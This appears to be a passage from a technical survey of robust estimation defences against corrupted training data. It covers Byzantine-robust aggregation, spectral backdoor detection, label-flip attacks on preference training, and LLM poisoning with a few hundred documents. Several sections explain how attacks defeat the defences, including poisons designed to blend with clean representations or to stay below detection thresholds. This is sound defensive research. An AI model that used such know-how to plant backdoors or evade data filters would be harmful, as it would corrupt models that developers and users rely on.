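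If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters, Sever stops at a point where the true gradient is of order σ√ε, regardless of the dimension. For a convex loss, such a point is close to the best one. For a neural network it may not be, because the gradient can also be small at a poor solution. The theorems can also require a lot of data. The one for linear regression requires about d⁵/ε² samples, which is a trillion for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

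The experiments used far less data. One trained a spam classifier on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features, fewer examples than dimensions. With 1 percent planted emails, Sever's error was 7.3 percent under the most damaging attack, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for the baselines and 3 percent on clean data. In a drug-design data set with 10 percent outliers, the mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 on clean data. The version in these tests removed a fixed share of examples in each round, so it required the value of ε.

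With 3 percent planted emails, Sever's error rose to 13.5 percent. Some of the outliers were classified correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. They began to harm the model only after Sever had removed the other outliers. A third round of filtering reduced the error under these attacks to at most 7.4 percent.

A simpler defence removes the examples with the largest loss. It fails when outliers change the model so much that the model fits them better than the clean data. On synthetic data with 1.5 percent outliers, this defence had an error above 30 percent under its most damaging attack, while Sever came close to the clean error of 5.8 percent. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) returns to filtering by loss and proves that it converges. The proof assumes that a single setting of the parameters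 is optimal for every clean example, which noisy data would violate.

### Training on many machines

In distributed training, each of M machines computes a gradient from its own n examples and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients. In federated learning, a common variant, the machines belong to users who keep their data private. A faulty or hijacked machine can send anything, much like an adversarial agent in a bandit team.

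Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that for strongly convex losses no algorithm can have an error below order

α/√n + 1/√(nM),

where α is the share of adversarial machines. This is (α + 1/√M)/√n, with the same factor as in the regret of the bandit team. A trimmed mean of each coordinate achieves this rate as far as α, n and M are concerned. The proof has to deal with a problem that the bandit algorithms avoided by collecting new data in every phase. Here each machine keeps the same examples throughout, so the later gradients depend on the earlier ones. Yin and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for all parameter settings at once.

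Their formula leaves out the dimension, and coordinatewise methods do badly when it is large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the methods for gradients with bounded covariance. The table gives their rates without logarithmic factors, for d = 100, n = 10,000, M = 1,000 and α = 0.05. The last column shows the number of server operations per round, without constants.

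| Aggregator | Error bound | Example | Server operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise median or trimmed mean | √(αd/n + d²/(nM)) | 0.039 | 10⁵ |
| Filter | √(α/n + d²/(nM)) | 0.032 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Filter on averages of random buckets | √(α/n + d/(nM)) | 0.004 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lower bound for any method | √(α/n + d/(nM)) | 0.004 | – |

The filter removes the factor d from the corruption term, but its bound here is barely better than the median's because the sampling term still contains d². Averaging the machines' vectors in random buckets first, as in the heavy-tailed case, removes that factor too. A better proof can't give the coordinatewise methods a matching bound, since the term αd/n is also a lower bound on their squared error.

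If the gradients have light tails, the corruption term of the coordinatewise methods is of order α√(d/n), which is smaller than the filter's √(α/n) when d is less than 1/α, or 20 in this example. In experiments with five attacks on two data sets, the high-dimensional methods of Zhu and colleagues were always the best or close to it.

All these rates assume the honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. If the variance differs between machines, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) suggests giving them different batch sizes so that their gradients are about equally noisy. This doesn't help if the average gradients differ, as they would between users with different habits.

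### Models with millions of parameters

The operation counts in the table grow with d³, so running the filter on a neural network's whole gradient is impossible. Published implementations therefore split each gradient into blocks of, for example, 1,000 coordinates and filtered each block separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) shows that this gives up the method's main advantage. An adversary can cause an error of order √α in every block at once, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of blocks. A network with 262,144 parameters has 263 blocks, so the error is about 16 times larger than the theoretical bound for the whole vector. In several tests where 20 percent of the machines were adversarial, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to below 10 percent.

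Choudhary and colleagues consider the heavy computation unavoidable, because any accurate aggregator must in effect find the direction of greatest variance. But finding that direction doesn't require a d × d matrix. With M = 100 machines, the server can use the M × M matrix of inner products between their gradients. That takes about M²d operations, or 2.6 billion for this network, while d³ is about 2 × 10¹⁶. The attack shows that splitting into blocks is unsafe, but it shows much less about filtering in general.

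*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) answered the criticism with RandEigen, a filter that projects the gradients onto a much smaller number of random directions, finds the suspicious vectors there, and averages the full gradients of the remaining machines. It stops when the largest variance no longer changes between rounds, so it doesn't need a threshold from clean data. A round took about 2.5 seconds on small image classifiers, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the block-based filters.

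When 20 percent of the machines were adversarial and used the attack on blocks, a handwritten-digit classifier reached 93.4 percent accuracy with RandEigen and 9.8 percent with the block-based filter. BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, reached 92.7 percent accuracy on a sentiment task with RandEigen and 43.7 percent with the filter. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points.

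The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers α below 1/12 and bounds the expected error by √20 · (2/α + 2) times the largest standard deviation of the honest gradients. This factor is 188 at α = 0.05 and 903 at α = 0.01, so the guarantee gets worse as the data get cleaner. The largest standard deviation is also big when there are few machines. If 100 honest gradients have independent noise in 262,144 coordinates, their largest standard deviation in any direction is about 52 times that of a single coordinate. The bound can therefore allow large errors in a large model, even though it does not explicitly depend on d.

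*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses random projections to speed up other aggregators, such as the geometric median. The server computes a weight for each machine from the projected gradients, then applies those weights to the full gradients. With 100 machines, the theorem requires about 8,000 projected dimensions to keep the bound on the error from corruption within three times its value without projection, and about 200,000 to limit the increase to 22 percent. The method saves a lot of computation on large models, but it does not remove the factor of √d in the geometric median's error.

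### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the adversary. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used excess variance to find the training examples that plant a backdoor. The trigger may be a tiny change to an image that is hard to see in the pixels, but a network that has learned the backdoor relies on the trigger, so the poisoned examples stand out in its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before choosing a label.

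The method takes all training examples with a given label and finds the direction in which their representations vary most. It then removes the examples farthest out along this direction and retrains the network. It uses the filter's scoring step, but applies it to representations instead of gradients, and to clean the data set instead of estimating a mean. In most tests on small colour images, with 5 or 10 percent of a class poisoned, retraining almost eliminated the backdoor.

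The method works only if the poisoned examples are far enough from the rest, and numerous enough, to dominate the variance. If 1 percent of the examples are poisoned and lie 30 standard deviations from the others in some direction v, they raise the variance along v from 1 to about 9.9. But if the clean images have variance 25 in another direction, perhaps because some show an animal's face and others its whole body, the method uses that direction instead and removes clean images.

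*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case. It first robustly estimates the covariance of the clean representations, then rescales the data so that natural variation is about equal in all directions. In the example, the poisoned points would then stand out. Unlike the original method, SPECTRE depends on a robust estimator, and it scores the points with the many-direction method of Dong, Hopkins and Li.

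Rescaling can't help if the representations of poisoned and clean examples are barely separated. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an adversary who anticipates such defences can design poisoned examples whose representations largely mix with the clean ones.

### False preferences

Developers often train language models on human feedback. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. An adversary among the raters can reverse some of the comparisons.

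Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) gave the first provable methods for this problem in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They assume that an adversary has corrupted an ε fraction of the comparisons. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, leaving out those that fit worst, and build a confidence set around it. They then look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model in that set, using a corruption-robust reinforcement learning method as a subroutine. They thus handle the comparisons with trimmed regression, and any robust averaging takes place inside the subroutine.

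*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For the simple class of models in the paper's theory, reversing a comparison changes its gradient by β·v, where v is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and β is a training constant. This change doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the developer can compute its size before training. The main method, Trim-K, doesn't try to determine which comparisons are false. It removes the K comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, where K is an upper bound on the number of reversals.

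High-dimensional robust estimation would add little here because the ordinary average is already accurate to order ε. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so reversing one comparison changes its gradient by at most 2β. Reversing an ε share of the comparisons therefore moves the average gradient by at most 2βε, regardless of the dimension d.

Trimming also discards honest comparisons. The explicit bound that Yang and colleagues give for Trim-K is never lower than the worst case for ordinary DPO, because it contains the same sum over the K most influential comparisons, plus further terms. The support for trimming therefore comes from the experiments, which used 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent reversed.

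When the reversals affected the most influential comparisons, trimming reduced the divergence from a model trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. Under an attack aimed at a particular target model, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9 percent compared with the same penalized training without trimming. The main experiments fitted a simple model to 384 features of each response, so they don't show how a full language model would behave.

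*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses robust mean estimation, but only in one dimension. A common way to train language models on reasoning problems is to compare each answer's reward with the batch average. Li and colleagues replace this average with a median of robust block averages, because automatic graders sometimes give extreme scores. Their method did better than the standard one when rewards were noisy, but their theory covers heavy-tailed noise, not an adversary.

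### A few hundred documents

Training on huge amounts of text gives language models little protection against poisoning, even though an adversary can hardly control a noticeable share of that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

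The main experiments tested a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is still unknown whether the number stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

Robust mean estimation limits the error in the average gradient, but an attack of this kind can succeed with a tiny error. If ε is 0.0000016, the guarantee for data with bounded variance allows an error of order √ε, or about 0.0013 standard deviations. Poisoned examples with gradients of ordinary size shift even the plain average by less than that, so an estimator can meet its guarantee without removing any of them.

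A simplified model shows why such a small error can matter. Suppose that one parameter affects the output only when the trigger is present. Clean text never contains the trigger, so it contributes nothing to this parameter's gradient. Each poisoned document moves the parameter in the same direction and nothing moves it back, so the total movement depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. In the analysis of Prasad and colleagues, the clean loss has zero curvature in this direction, so bounding the gradient's error does not bound the parameter's error. Real networks don't separate their parameters so neatly, but the model is consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents.

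The excess variance is also too small to detect. At this ε, the poisoned gradients would have to lie about 800 standard deviations from the rest to double the variance in their direction. Computing the variance would also take a lot of memory, since the gradients of 1,000 examples for a model with 13 billion parameters take up 26 terabytes at two bytes per number.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might succeed without biasing any single update much. The attacks they stopped mostly produced unusually large gradients. Some methods for training large language models also suppress such gradients. *ROOT* (2025), for instance, applies soft-thresholding to outlying gradient components, but to keep training stable rather than to stop attacks. It would not suppress gradients of ordinary size, even if they came from poisoned text.
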